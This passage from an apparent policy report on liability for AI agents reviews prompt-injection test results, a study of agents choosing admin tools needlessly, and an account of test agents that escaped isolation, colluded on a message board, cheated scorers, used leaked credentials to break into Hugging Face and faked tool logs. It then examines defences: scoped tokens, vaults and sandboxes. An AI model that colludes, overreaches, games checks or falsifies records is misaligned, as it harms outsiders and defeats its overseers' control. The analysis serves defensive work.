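Contracts tend to leave much of the loss with the firm. Like those of other software vendors, AI vendors' standard business terms generally disclaim most warranties, make the customer responsible for how it uses the service and cap the vendor's liability, often at the fees paid over the previous year. If the firm pays $1,200 a year for its agent and owes its customers $30,000, such a cap would limit its claim against the vendor to $1,200. Many public connectors come with open-source licences such as the MIT licence, which supplies software "as is" and disclaims all liability.

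A large buyer may be able to negotiate a higher liability cap or a deadline for repairing security flaws, but a five-person firm usually has to accept the vendor's terms. The firm's customers never agreed to those terms, so the cap does not limit what they can claim from the vendor, if the law gives them a claim at all. The EU directive goes further and bars manufacturers from using contracts to exclude or limit their liability to injured people. Legislators who wanted connector makers to pay for unsafe defaults would need a similar rule to protect small firms, or vendors could rewrite their terms to shift the cost back to those firms.

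## How often agents are hijacked or exceed their task

A court would ask whether the deployer, developer or connector maker that owed the duty could have foreseen the harm, and perhaps how likely it was. In the worked example of Learned Hand's formula, the small firm had to install an email filter if the yearly chance of a damaging hijack was 2 per cent, but not if it was 0.5 per cent. Nobody appears to have measured that chance for ordinary firms, but researchers have measured how often test attacks succeed and how often agents use more power than a task needs. A few real incidents show the possible consequences.

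### The government tests of January 2025

In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes early tests it ran with help from the UK AI Security Institute. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models most resistant to hijacking. It worked in simulated versions of an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging app Slack and a bank. In each scenario, a user gave the agent a legitimate task that required it to read something containing an instruction to do harm. CAISI counted a hijack only if the agent completed the harmful task.

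The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. Staff from the two institutes then wrote new attacks aimed at this model. They developed the attacks on some of the workspace tasks and tested them on others they had held back, to check that the attacks worked beyond the tasks used to develop them. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, including a bank and a travel service, although staff had not designed them for these.

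Both cases used the same model, and only the attackers' effort differed. A deployer who saw only the first figure would have badly underestimated the risk from an attacker willing to spend a few days trying.

CAISI also compared single and repeated attempts at five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to copying and deleting the user's largest files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57 per cent with one attempt and 80 per cent with 25. Success rates varied widely between tasks, and the agent was much more likely to run a malicious program than to steal files.

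### Hijacking rates for 2026 models

Newer models resist hijacking far better, so the 81 per cent figure is out of date. Most of the recent figures come from system cards, the safety documents that some developers publish with their models, and most concern Anthropic's models. The technology news site VentureBeat compared what four developers had published by mid-2026. Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4.8 in four kinds of use and reported the effect of repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 against known attacks on connectors. Meta used the same public test as CAISI, and Google had published no hijacking results for Gemini 3.

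Some of Anthropic's figures come from tests by Gray Swan, an outside security firm. Two articles in The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, report results for three models. VentureBeat reports results for Opus 4.6 from that model's system card.

| Model | Setting | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Source |
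|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Strong attacks in a Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding, no safeguards | 0% | 0% after 200 | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, with safeguards | – | 57.1% after 200 | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.8 | General Gray Swan test | – | 5.5% after 15 | The Decoder |
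| Opus 5 | General Gray Swan test | – | 2.0% after 15 | The Decoder |

Attackers' success against Opus 4.6 depended heavily on the agent's job. They never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, but they usually did eventually when the model operated a computer through its screen. A firm therefore can't use the coding result alone to judge the risk of an agent that clicks through a bank's website.

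Repeated attempts help an attacker, though less than simple arithmetic suggests. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For Opus 4.5's *p* of 4.7 per cent, the formula predicts a 38 per cent chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and 99 per cent in 100. Gray Swan measured 33.6 and 63 per cent. Some attacks probably failed almost every time, while others worked fairly often. A firm therefore cannot calculate its exposure from a single-attempt rate.

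Developers also count successful attacks in different ways. In one browser test, Anthropic gave an attacker 100 attempts in each scenario and reported that 8.0 per cent of the attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded without safeguards. The share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded could be much higher. VentureBeat puts the rate for a browser agent on the newer Opus 4.8 at about 31 per cent before safeguards, but this does not show that the newer model is weaker, because the two tests may have counted different things.

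Opus 5 was not hijacked in any of 129 browser scenarios. This is a large improvement, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the result would be consistent with a true hijacking rate of up to about 2.3 per cent. The result also applies to Anthropic's own software, and a firm that builds its own agent on the same model may have weaker protection. Firms that choose other models may be at even greater risk, because CAISI found that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were more vulnerable to hijacking than leading American ones.

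### Choosing a more powerful tool than the task needs

An agent can use too much power even when nobody is attacking it. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks in fields such as business, healthcare and databases. Each task came with six tools, any of which could do the job alone. Three had limited powers and three had broader ones, such as administrator access. The limited tools at first returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection, but would work on a later try. A model failed if it used one of the broader tools within five turns while it still had a limited one left to try.

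In one task, a user asked an agent running on the small open model Qwen3-4B to enrol a student on a biology course. The ordinary enrolment tool reported that its service was temporarily unavailable. Without retrying, the agent switched to an administrator's tool that bypassed the enrolment rules.

Six of the 11 models failed on more than 30 per cent of the tasks, and the worst, Qwen3-8B, failed on 64.9 per cent. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 each failed on fewer than 10 per cent. On the business tasks, which are closest to the invoice agent's work, failure rates ranged from zero for Claude 4.6 Sonnet to 61.8 per cent for Qwen3-8B.

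Errors made overreach much more common. GPT-5.2 went straight to a powerful tool in 5 tasks, switched to one after trying one limited tool in 13 tasks, and switched after trying two in 35. An invoice agent might behave well for months and then overreach when the bank's connection is unreliable.

Yang and colleagues also tested three remedies. Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce overreach. It cut one Qwen2.5 model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9 to 6.7 per cent, but the model's use of needlessly powerful tools rose from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent. Written instructions to prefer limited tools, and to retry them before moving to stronger ones, reduced overreach but worked less well once tools began to fail.

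Training models specifically to prefer limited tools worked best. The researchers showed models examples of cautious choices, then rewarded them for finishing tasks with limited tools and penalised them for choosing powerful ones too readily. Qwen3-8B's failure rate fell from 64.9 to 27.0 per cent, and its scores on general tests barely fell. A small firm can write the instructions itself, but it usually has to rely on the model's developer for the training.

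None of these figures measures how often agents caused harm. The agents had permission to use all six tools, and an agent that uses an administrator's tool to enrol the right student may hurt nobody. The researchers also designed every task so that a limited tool failed at first but was good enough for the job, which isn't always true of real tools. But the results give deployers notice that an agent with a powerful tool meant for emergencies may use it for routine work.

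### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, over which California has sued OpenAI, began as an OpenAI test of how well its models could break into software. The test used 898 exercises called ExploitGym, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone and attack only its own practice target. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the exercises, and some may have had no solution.

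OpenAI let outside researchers examine what happened next. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported their findings for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had found one another on an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

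The agents' recorded reasoning suggests that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI's software would score them. Many could already produce the answer an exercise required, but they had found it by cheating and expected the scorer to check their method. It did not, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

No person told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and no outsider had hijacked them. For OpenAI, this was uninstructed action, although Hugging Face experienced it as an ordinary break-in. The line between hijacking and uninstructed action is less clear for individual agents, because many joined in after reading another agent's message. When one hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. An agent that acts on such a message is somewhat like an invoice agent that obeys a stranger's email.

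Exposed credentials gave the agents much of their access. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 10 July one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, checked that they still worked and posted them for the other agents. The agents combined these with flaws in Hugging Face's software to run commands on 41 of its servers, where they collected more powerful credentials, including some for the company's cloud services, code and messaging. Whoever left the 14 credentials in public is perhaps the closest counterpart here to a gun owner who leaves a weapon unlocked, because an agent they could not have predicted took the credentials and used them against somebody else.

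Lapses at other organisations also helped the agents. They used an exposed credential belonging to a customer of another online service, and took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put on the internet without a login. At OpenAI, many test agents shared a single credential for an internal service, which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn against. Agents later read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

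Hugging Face noticed the attack first, through a pattern in the security alerts it sorts with AI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no tampering with public models. The company did not yet know whose agents were responsible. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, lists five customer datasets among the material the agents reached.

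On 19 July an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving credentials in the company's systems. The next day OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and the two companies realised they might be investigating the same event.

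OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and other agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in an ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. These warnings are stronger evidence of foreseeability than any published hijacking rate because they concerned OpenAI's own agents in the same research environment. They gave OpenAI knowledge closer to what Sharon Kask knew about Jason Rivers than to a general awareness that thieves exist.

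METR's findings have limits. The three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and accepted no payment, but they used free access to its models worth about $400,000, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and could not rule out that the model had misled them.

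The researchers also found faked records of tool use in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The observed fakes were small trials, but such fakes are a problem for any liability rule that relies on an agent's log, as Yao's framework does.

The attack is weak evidence of how often an invoice agent will exceed its task, because an ordinary firm does not set tens of thousands of agents to work on hacking exercises with safeguards turned off, and OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have detected the behaviour. It is stronger evidence of how much harm agents can do to outsiders when developers test them. Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release, according to Axios.

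### Incidents at ordinary deployers

The agent that accepted the Davos sponsorship and the assistant that altered a gym's booking system each did something it had not been told to do, with no attacker involved. Both were doing errands that an ordinary person or firm might give them, so these cases are more relevant to the invoice agent than the attack on Hugging Face is, even though the losses were much smaller. But they became known because journalists found them interesting, so they are weak evidence of how often similar errands go wrong.

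### From test rates to a firm's yearly risk

A hijacking test measures how often an agent obeys a hostile message that has already reached it. A small firm's yearly risk also depends on how many such messages arrive and on whether anything stops the resulting payment or email.

Suppose each skilled hijacking email has a 0.5 per cent chance (an invented figure) of making the invoice agent send customers a thief's account number. The yearly risk would be about 1.0 per cent with two such emails a year and about 1.5 per cent with three. In the earlier example, the filter was worth its cost if the yearly risk exceeded roughly 1.07 per cent, so the firm would be careless not to install it if it expected three emails, but not if it expected two. The firm has no way of knowing whether to expect none or hundreds.

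Hijacking rates in laboratory tests may overstate the danger to a five-person business. The attackers in these tests are often experts with many attempts, and they might never target a business that small. A simulated bank may also lack the fraud checks of a real one.

The rates may also understate the risk. Attackers can adapt to a new model, as the government institutes did in 2025. They can also send one email to thousands of firms that use the same agent product. At a success rate of 0.5 per cent, an email to 50,000 firms would hijack about 250 of their agents, even though the risk to each firm was small.

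*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions. For example, an email in March might lead the invoice agent to save false bank details in its memory, which it might not use until it pays a bill in April. A test that ends after one session would miss this.

These gaps are a bigger problem for Hand's formula than for foreseeability. In *Jupin* it was enough that Kask could foresee a shooting, without any estimate of its probability. Hijacking tests have been public since January 2025, so a deployer would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen an agent being hijacked through an email. But a court deciding whether a particular precaution was worth its cost would still lack a reliable figure for the risk.

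Existing collections of incidents don't show how often agents are hijacked or exceed their task. METR has documented 44 cases in which major developers' agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants AI companies to track such cases systematically. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, is a short AI-generated summary of the attack. Lists like these show what can go wrong, but calculating a rate also requires knowing how many agents worked without trouble.

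An insurer or regulator could collect better data from firms that use similar agents. Each firm would need to report how many agents it runs, what they can access and which precautions are in place. For each incident, it would also need to report whether the cause was a stolen credential, a hijacking or an uninstructed action, how much was lost and who lost it. The data would have to include blocked attacks, because otherwise a firm with good defences would look the same as one that nobody had attacked.

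Among 1,000 firms like the one in the example, a yearly risk of 2 per cent would produce about 20 damaging hijacks a year, and a risk of 0.5 per cent would produce about 5. One year of complete records would probably be enough to tell the two risks apart. Getting complete records would be harder, because a hijacked agent's log can look legitimate and a customer who pays a thief may never learn that an agent wrote the email.

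## Whether narrower credentials and permissions reduce the harm

A deployer can limit what its agent can do after reading a hostile email, even though it cannot control how many such emails arrive and usually cannot retrain the model to resist them. If the invoice agent's bank credential covers only payments to suppliers the firm already knows, the bank will refuse a request to pay a thief's new account, whether the request came from a hijacker or from the agent's own mistake.

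Narrowing credentials and permissions follows the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They also wanted systems to check every access attempt, including those after a successful first check.

### Five levels of least privilege

Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels at which a deployer can apply the principle to an agent. For the invoice agent, they would work like this:

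1. Tool inventory: which tools the model can see. An agent that only has to summarise the week's invoices does not need a payment tool.
2. Invocation: which call the surrounding software allows now. It might allow a payment only after matching the invoice to an order.
3. Arguments: the details inside the call, such as the payee and the amount.
4. Data: what a tool sends back. A request for one supplier's account number need not return the whole supplier file.
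5. Delegation: what the agent can pass to other agents. A sub-agent that reads attachments should not inherit the power to pay.

Software for building agents often stops at the first level. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an audit of three agent frameworks, all of which controlled which tools an agent could see, but none of which checked the details of individual calls by default. This gap helps the thief in the invoice example, who needs to change only the account number on a plausible payment made with the agent's usual tool.

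Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, exploited the same gap in a simulated smart home. The home's agent used CaMeL, a defence that fixes the order of tool calls before the agent reads any outside text. The owner asked the agent to give their daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had added text containing a different ID to that message. The agent made the planned calls in order but gave access to a stranger.

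Delegation creates a further gap. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes agents that split a task among sub-agents, which may delegate in turn, so authority is passed along and an attacker can target any agent in the chain. In the earlier case, where a finance agent paid a bill during a request for a summary, the main agent had not passed on its read-only limit.

### Tokens that fit one task and soon expire

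A deployer can build some of these limits into the credential itself. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, tested task-scoped tokens, which work roughly as follows:

1. Someone other than the model lists the actions and resources the task needs.
2. A server signs a token that contains this list and an expiry time.
3. The model requests an action, and the deployer's software attaches the token.
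4. The receiving service checks the signature and expiry time, then compares the request with the list. It refuses anything that is not there.
5. The model learns of the refusal and can continue with the permitted part of the task.

The expiry time and the list protect against different failures. If the invoice agent's token works only from 2 p.m. to 5 p.m. on Fridays, a thief who steals it that evening can't use it. But a hijacker acts through the agent while the token is valid, so only the list limits the damage. Some tokens require the sender to prove that it holds a matching private key. This stops a thief who has copied the token but not a hijacker, because the agent's own software supplies the proof.

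SANS Institute (2026), a security training organisation, reported that 92 per cent of the organisations it surveyed did not replace the credentials held by software even once every 90 days.

An agent that uses single-use tokens can still make the same payment twice. If it crashes after paying a bill and then resumes, its software may obtain a fresh token and pay the bill again. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites research that found this problem when agents retried, delegated or resumed their work. To prevent it, the server that issued the tokens had to keep a lasting count of how many times the agent had acted on each approval.

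### Keeping the secret in a vault

An agent may be able to read a credential stored on its own machine, and an employee who pastes a key into a conversation gives it to the model directly. A credential vault moves the secret to a separate service. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, describe one made by their own company, Corvic AI:

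1. An administrator stores the secret in the vault, together with the internet address of the service it is for.
2. The agent receives only a label for the connection, such as "bank".
3. The agent's code sends a request without any credential.
4. Outside the agent's environment, the vault checks the destination and adds the secret if the address matches.
5. The service's reply goes back to the agent.

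The vault passed all 16 checks that Kenney and colleagues ran. Code running in the agent's closed environment, outside the vault, obtained an authenticated reply from the code-hosting site GitHub, but the researchers could not find the credential in the places they searched, including that environment's settings and the code's outgoing request. They also sent requests to three websites that repeat back whatever they receive, and none of the replies contained the credential.

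One connection failed because the vault put the key in the request's header, but the service required it in the web address. Nothing leaked, but the service returned an error and the connection was unusable until someone corrected the setting.

A vault reduces the number of places from which a thief can copy a secret. Kenney and colleagues cite a count by the security company GitGuardian, which found nearly 24 million secrets in code published on GitHub in 2024, though some may no longer have worked.

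The vault does much less to limit an agent with too much access, because a token that can write or delete can still do so when the vault supplies it. Kenney and colleagues, who work for the vendor, used their own judgement to score each threat out of 25 before and after adding the vault. They lowered the score for pasted secrets from 25 to 4, but for excessive access only from 20 to 15. They lowered the score for prompt injection from 25 to 12 without running any hijacking tests.

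### The invoice agent before and after

Suppose the small firm has $250,000 in its account, 40 regular suppliers and a rule that the owner approves any payment above $10,000. It replaces the agent's all-purpose bank key with a narrower token:

| | All-purpose key | Narrow token |
|---|---|---|
| Payees | Any account | The 40 suppliers' recorded accounts |
| Limit | The balance, $250,000 | $10,000 a payment and $30,000 a week |
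| Hours | Until someone cancels it | Friday, 2 p.m. to 5 p.m. |
| Location | The agent's settings | A vault |

The firm also stops the agent from editing supplier records. When the thief's email asks it to update a supplier's bank details and pay the open invoices, both requests now fail. A hijacker could still make the agent pay real suppliers too much or too early, but no more than $30,000 a week, and the firm could ask for the money back.

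The weekly limit is as important as the limit on each payment. Without a weekly limit, a hijacker could empty the account with 25 payments of $10,000. According to Surapani and colleagues, limiting the combined effect of many permitted actions is one of the main unsolved problems in controlling agents.

None of these changes stops a hijacked agent from emailing the thief's account number to the firm's customers. To prevent that, the firm would have to make the mailbox credential read-only or allow messages only to suppliers.

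### What the 2026 experiments found

Researchers tested controls at several of the five levels during 2026. The table shows how often attacks succeeded without and with each control. The tests differed too much from one another to show which control is best.

In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) hid dangerous tools until the agent needed them and had authorisation. In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) checked the details of each tool call.

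| Control | Without it | With it | Effect on legitimate work | Added cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-scoped tokens | 8.9–37.8% | 0% | No permitted request refused | None measurable, or about 12–22 milliseconds with a separate policy program | Hagverdiyev |
| Hiding tools until authorised | 25% | 0% | All tasks needing authorisation completed | 17% more text for the model to process | Iyer and Babu |
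| Rules on the flow of information | 39.1% | 0% | Between 24.4 points worse and 11.1 points better, depending on the test and the number of tools | From none to about 4 seconds a task | Ji and colleagues |
| Checks on arguments | 21.2% | 0% | 2.0 points worse | 1.63 times the running time | Li and colleagues |

An attack rate of zero doesn't necessarily mean that a defence works well. *MetaPermit* (2026) points out that a defence can reach a very low attack rate by preventing the agent from doing anything. The design of a test can also make a rate of zero likely.

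Hagverdiyev's design isolates the effect of the token particularly well. A model may follow a hostile instruction on one run and not on the next, so a difference between separate runs may be due to chance rather than the token. Hagverdiyev therefore recorded each model request once and submitted it unchanged under a broad token and three kinds of scoped token, resetting the simulated system each time. The test used five small models and 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments.

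The models made 2,054 requests outside their tasks after reading hostile text, and 1,649 of them succeeded under the broad token. The scoped tokens blocked them all, but did not make the models less likely to be misled by hostile text. After a refusal, the agents continued safely in 54 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the token. Hagverdiyev did not check whether the agents finished their tasks correctly.

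The absence of harmful actions under the scoped tokens follows almost directly from the experiment's definitions. Hagverdiyev counted a request as harmful only if it fell outside a list of permitted actions and resources, and gave the scoped tokens the same list. This also explains why there were no false refusals. The experiment therefore shows how much harm a correct scope can prevent, but not whether a busy firm could write one. Two harmful actions under the broad token happened when the agent had seen no hostile text, which is weak evidence that scopes can also block harmful actions nobody instructed the agent to take.

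Iyer and Babu limited which tools an agent could see. Their method hid a dangerous tool until a trusted step had recorded the necessary authorisation, such as a user's confirmation of a payment. They compared it with an earlier method that showed an agent only the tools needed next, however dangerous they were. They tried three wordings of a hostile instruction on each of 80 tasks. All seven commercial and open models made the dangerous call in 25 per cent of trials under the earlier method and in none under the new one.

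The figures are identical because of how Iyer and Babu built the test. In 20 of the 80 tasks, the earlier method revealed a dangerous shortcut, and every model took it when told to. The attack rate returned to 25 per cent when the hostile text could forge the record of authorisation. An invoice agent that accepted "the owner has approved this" from an email would have the same weakness.

Ji and colleagues used mandatory access control, in which central rules override the agent's decisions. They labelled each tool according to what it touched, how much damage it could do and whether its output was trustworthy. One rule blocked any moderately or highly sensitive action that followed from untrusted outside content. On AgentDojo, a public test with simulated office, travel, Slack and banking tasks, the rules cut the attack success rate in the banking tasks from 51.4 per cent to zero.

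Applied as written, that rule would block every payment by the invoice agent, which reads outsiders' emails and then makes payments. The firm could label the mailbox as trusted, which would remove the protection, or have a person decide on each payment. Ji and colleagues measured legitimate work on other sets of tasks, so their zero for banking does not show that an agent could still do the banking.

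Li and colleagues address the case closest to the invoice agent's. In their example, a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a particular bill, but hostile text elsewhere contains an instruction to send the same amount to another account. Before the agent reads any outside text, a separate model uses the user's request to list the permitted tools, specify the acceptable source of each detail and set a budget. An ordinary program then checks every tool call against these limits, and allows the payment only if the recipient came from the bill.

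This protection depends on the source being trustworthy. If the thief forged the bill itself, the account number would come from the approved source and the payment would go through. The firm should therefore take account numbers from its own supplier records. The checks were also fairly fast, whereas CaMeL, the defence that failed in the smart home, took 12.95 times as long as an unprotected agent in the same comparison.

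Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, addressed the question of who writes the scope, which Hagverdiyev left open. Noyan trained a small model to read descriptions of tasks from six departments of an invented company and predict which of 15 permissions each task needed. Noyan then weighted each permission by how dangerous it was and measured how much of the total weight each method removed, compared with giving every agent every permission.

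Limits based on the department alone removed 27.9 per cent of this weighted access. Adding the model's predictions for each task raised the figure to 84.4 per cent. Permissions that suit a person's whole job are evidently much too broad for most single tasks. But Noyan ran no attacks, and the measure also counts the removal of permissions that a task needed, so a system that refused everything would score 100 per cent. A hostile email that altered the task description could also lead the model to grant too much access.

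### A survey that appears to show a large benefit

These experiments took place in simulations. The best-known figure from real organisations comes from Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026), which reports that 76 per cent of organisations with over-privileged AI systems had an AI-related incident, against 17 per cent of those that gave AI only the access it needed. Teleport (2026) said in a press release that over-privileged systems "Drive 4.5x Higher Incident Rates", and Infosecurity Magazine repeated the claim in its headline, *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*.

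Teleport sells software that controls what people, machines and AI agents can access, so it benefits if customers believe this. It commissioned Eleven Market Research to interview 205 security and infrastructure leaders by telephone in December 2025. Each worked at an organisation with at least 500 employees, far more than the small firm with the invoice agent has.

Teleport does not give the sizes of the two groups, but its other figures offer a clue. Seventy per cent of respondents said that their AI systems had more access than a person would get in the same role. If those respondents are the over-privileged group, the overall incident rate would be

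0.70 × 76% + 0.30 × 17% ≈ 58%

Teleport reports an overall rate of 59 per cent, with 35 per cent confirming incidents and 24 per cent suspecting them. The close match suggests that the comparison counts suspected incidents as well as confirmed ones, and that "over-privileged" meant having more access than a person would get, rather than more than the task needs. On these assumptions, the group with narrower access contained about 62 organisations, of which only about 10 reported an incident.

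The gap between 76 and 17 per cent is still too large for chance to explain in a sample of this size, but its cause is unclear. Incident rates varied widely between industries, for example 84 per cent in financial services and 40 per cent in retail. A bank that runs many agents on complicated systems may be more likely both to grant broad access and to have an incident. Teleport published no comparison between otherwise similar organisations.

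An incident could also make an organisation more likely to report that its agent had too much access. An organisation that investigates an incident may discover the excess access, while one that has never had an incident may never check its agent's access. The same person answered both questions, so a bad experience could have influenced the answer about access.

In the same survey, organisations that were confident in their AI deployments had an incident rate of 72 per cent, against 33 per cent for the rest. Pitts (2026), in *2026 Research*, a post on Teleport's blog, explains that confident organisations are more likely to be running complex agents that they have not yet secured. The same explanation could account for some or all of the gap between organisations with broad and narrow access, so that gap alone does not show that narrowing access prevents incidents. Pitts nevertheless says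 in the post that least privilege "can reduce" incidents by up to 4.5 times.

Teleport's survey covered uses ranging from chat tools for engineers to automated compliance work, and an incident might have harmed only the organisation itself. A fairer test would take similar agents, narrow the access of a randomly chosen half, and count confirmed incidents in both halves over the next year. It would also count losses to outsiders separately.

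### Harm within the permitted limits

An agent can do harm without exceeding its permissions. The invoice agent's narrow token would let it pay a bill the firm disputes, if the supplier is on the list and the amount is below the limit. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that their method does not prevent misuse of a tool once the agent is legitimately authorised to use it.

This limitation matters most for the people a safe-storage duty would protect. If the firm wants the agent to answer customers' billing questions by email, the agent needs permission to email them, and a hijacker can use that permission to send them a false account number. A scope can limit who receives a message, but it cannot ensure that the message is true. The firm would need another control, such as a filter for bank details or a person's approval before sending.

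The services that agents connect to often make the problem worse by offering only broad permissions. In Noyan's experiment, one permission to read a company's database covered both harmless and confidential records. That permission accounted for a quarter of all the unneeded permissions the model granted. Noyan concluded that better predictions would not help much until someone divided such permissions into smaller ones.

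If the firm's bank offers only a general permission to make payments, the firm can put its own checking program between the agent and the bank. The program would hold the broad credential and refuse any payment to an unknown account. But a thief who stole the credential could send payment requests directly to the bank, so the firm would also need to keep it in something like a vault. A five-person firm may be unable to build either the program or the vault, and would then depend on the bank or the connector's maker to offer a narrower permission.

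Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that reviewing each agent's permissions separately misses this. Suppose the firm adds a second agent that updates supplier records. The invoice agent can pay only recorded suppliers, and the records agent cannot pay anyone. But if a thief uses an email to trick the records agent into changing a supplier's account number, the invoice agent will send that supplier's next payment to the thief without exceeding its limits.

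Parisel proposes mapping which agents can communicate directly or write something that another agent reads, and then examining what they could do together. The proposal is theoretical, and Parisel reports no experiment. But this firm could easily follow its advice, since the firm would only have to stop agents from changing suppliers' account numbers.

### Refusals, delay and upkeep

Narrow permissions sometimes block legitimate work. Surapani and colleagues recommend measuring wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users alongside security. In Noyan's main comparison, the small model withheld a permission the task needed in 21 per cent of cases and granted an unneeded one in 23 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 withheld a needed permission in 11 per cent but granted an unneeded one in 42 per cent. Noyan had decided in advance that a system ready for use should wrongly restrict fewer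 than 10 per cent of tasks and also meet a standard of precision, but none of the settings tested did both.

Cruder rules blocked more work in some departments. Noyan tried banning certain pairs of permissions, such as reading the database and contacting outside websites, without using the model's predictions. This blocked 6 to 31 per cent of legitimate tasks in three departments. Almost none of the blocked tasks would have used both permissions in a pair. They failed because the department held both, so the rule removed one before work began. Checking for the combination while the agent works might avoid this, but Noyan did not test it.

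Ji and colleagues had far fewer wrongful refusals. Their system made none on tasks that needed one or two tools, and stopped about 5 per cent of those that needed three or more. In both cases it blocked the agent from recording health data or booking an appointment after it consulted Wikipedia, which the researchers had labelled untrusted. They suggested labelling Wikipedia trusted, although anyone can edit it. Administrators will face many choices like this, because somebody has to label every tool. Ji and colleagues had a model propose the labels and people check them.

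Delay is a smaller problem for the invoice agent. A supplier will not notice if a payment takes a few seconds longer, although the same delay could annoy a customer in a conversation.

The burden depends mostly on how varied the agent's work is. The invoice agent does the same job every week, so the firm can write its permissions once. If the firm gains one new supplier a month and takes ten minutes to verify and add each one, the upkeep takes two hours a year. A general office assistant is much harder to restrict. If it handles 100 different tasks a week, lacks a needed permission for 21 of them, and interrupts its users for three minutes each time, they lose about an hour a week.

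In Learned Hand's terms, the burden of this precaution is therefore low for an agent with one repetitive job and considerably higher for a general assistant. Ji and colleagues' design lets users permanently allow a blocked pattern, and those who have lost an hour to refusals have good reason to do so.

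## What sandboxes, network limits and human approval add

A narrow credential limits what the invoice agent can do at the bank, but not what it can do on the computer where it runs. If the agent can run programs there, a hostile attachment might lead it to search the firm's files or send them to a stranger. Running the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what it can reach, reduces this danger. But the agent's payments and emails have to leave the sandbox, so the firm also needs spending limits, delays or a person's approval.

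### Files, processes and network

A sandbox typically lets an agent write only to a working folder and connect only to approved network locations. The operating system applies the same limits to any program the agent starts, even though it runs as a separate process. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, written by staff who attack agents to find weaknesses, also requires blocking changes to an agent's configuration files, because these can contain commands that later run outside the sandbox.

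Weaker controls check a command's wording rather than its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing files, mostly while writing software. In 77 of them, a rule covered the product's own file tools but not the general commands an agent could run. An agent that could not open a file with the product's tools could still print its contents with an ordinary command. Banning the usual delete command doesn't help much either, because a one-line program can delete the same file.

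Sandboxes contributed to 41 of the reports, either by blocking legitimate work or by leaving files inside the sandbox unprotected. When a sandbox blocks a command, some products offer to run it again outside the sandbox. Of the six products that Zhong and colleagues compared, two had a sandbox on by default, three had one that the user had to turn on, and one had none.

### Containers and virtual machines

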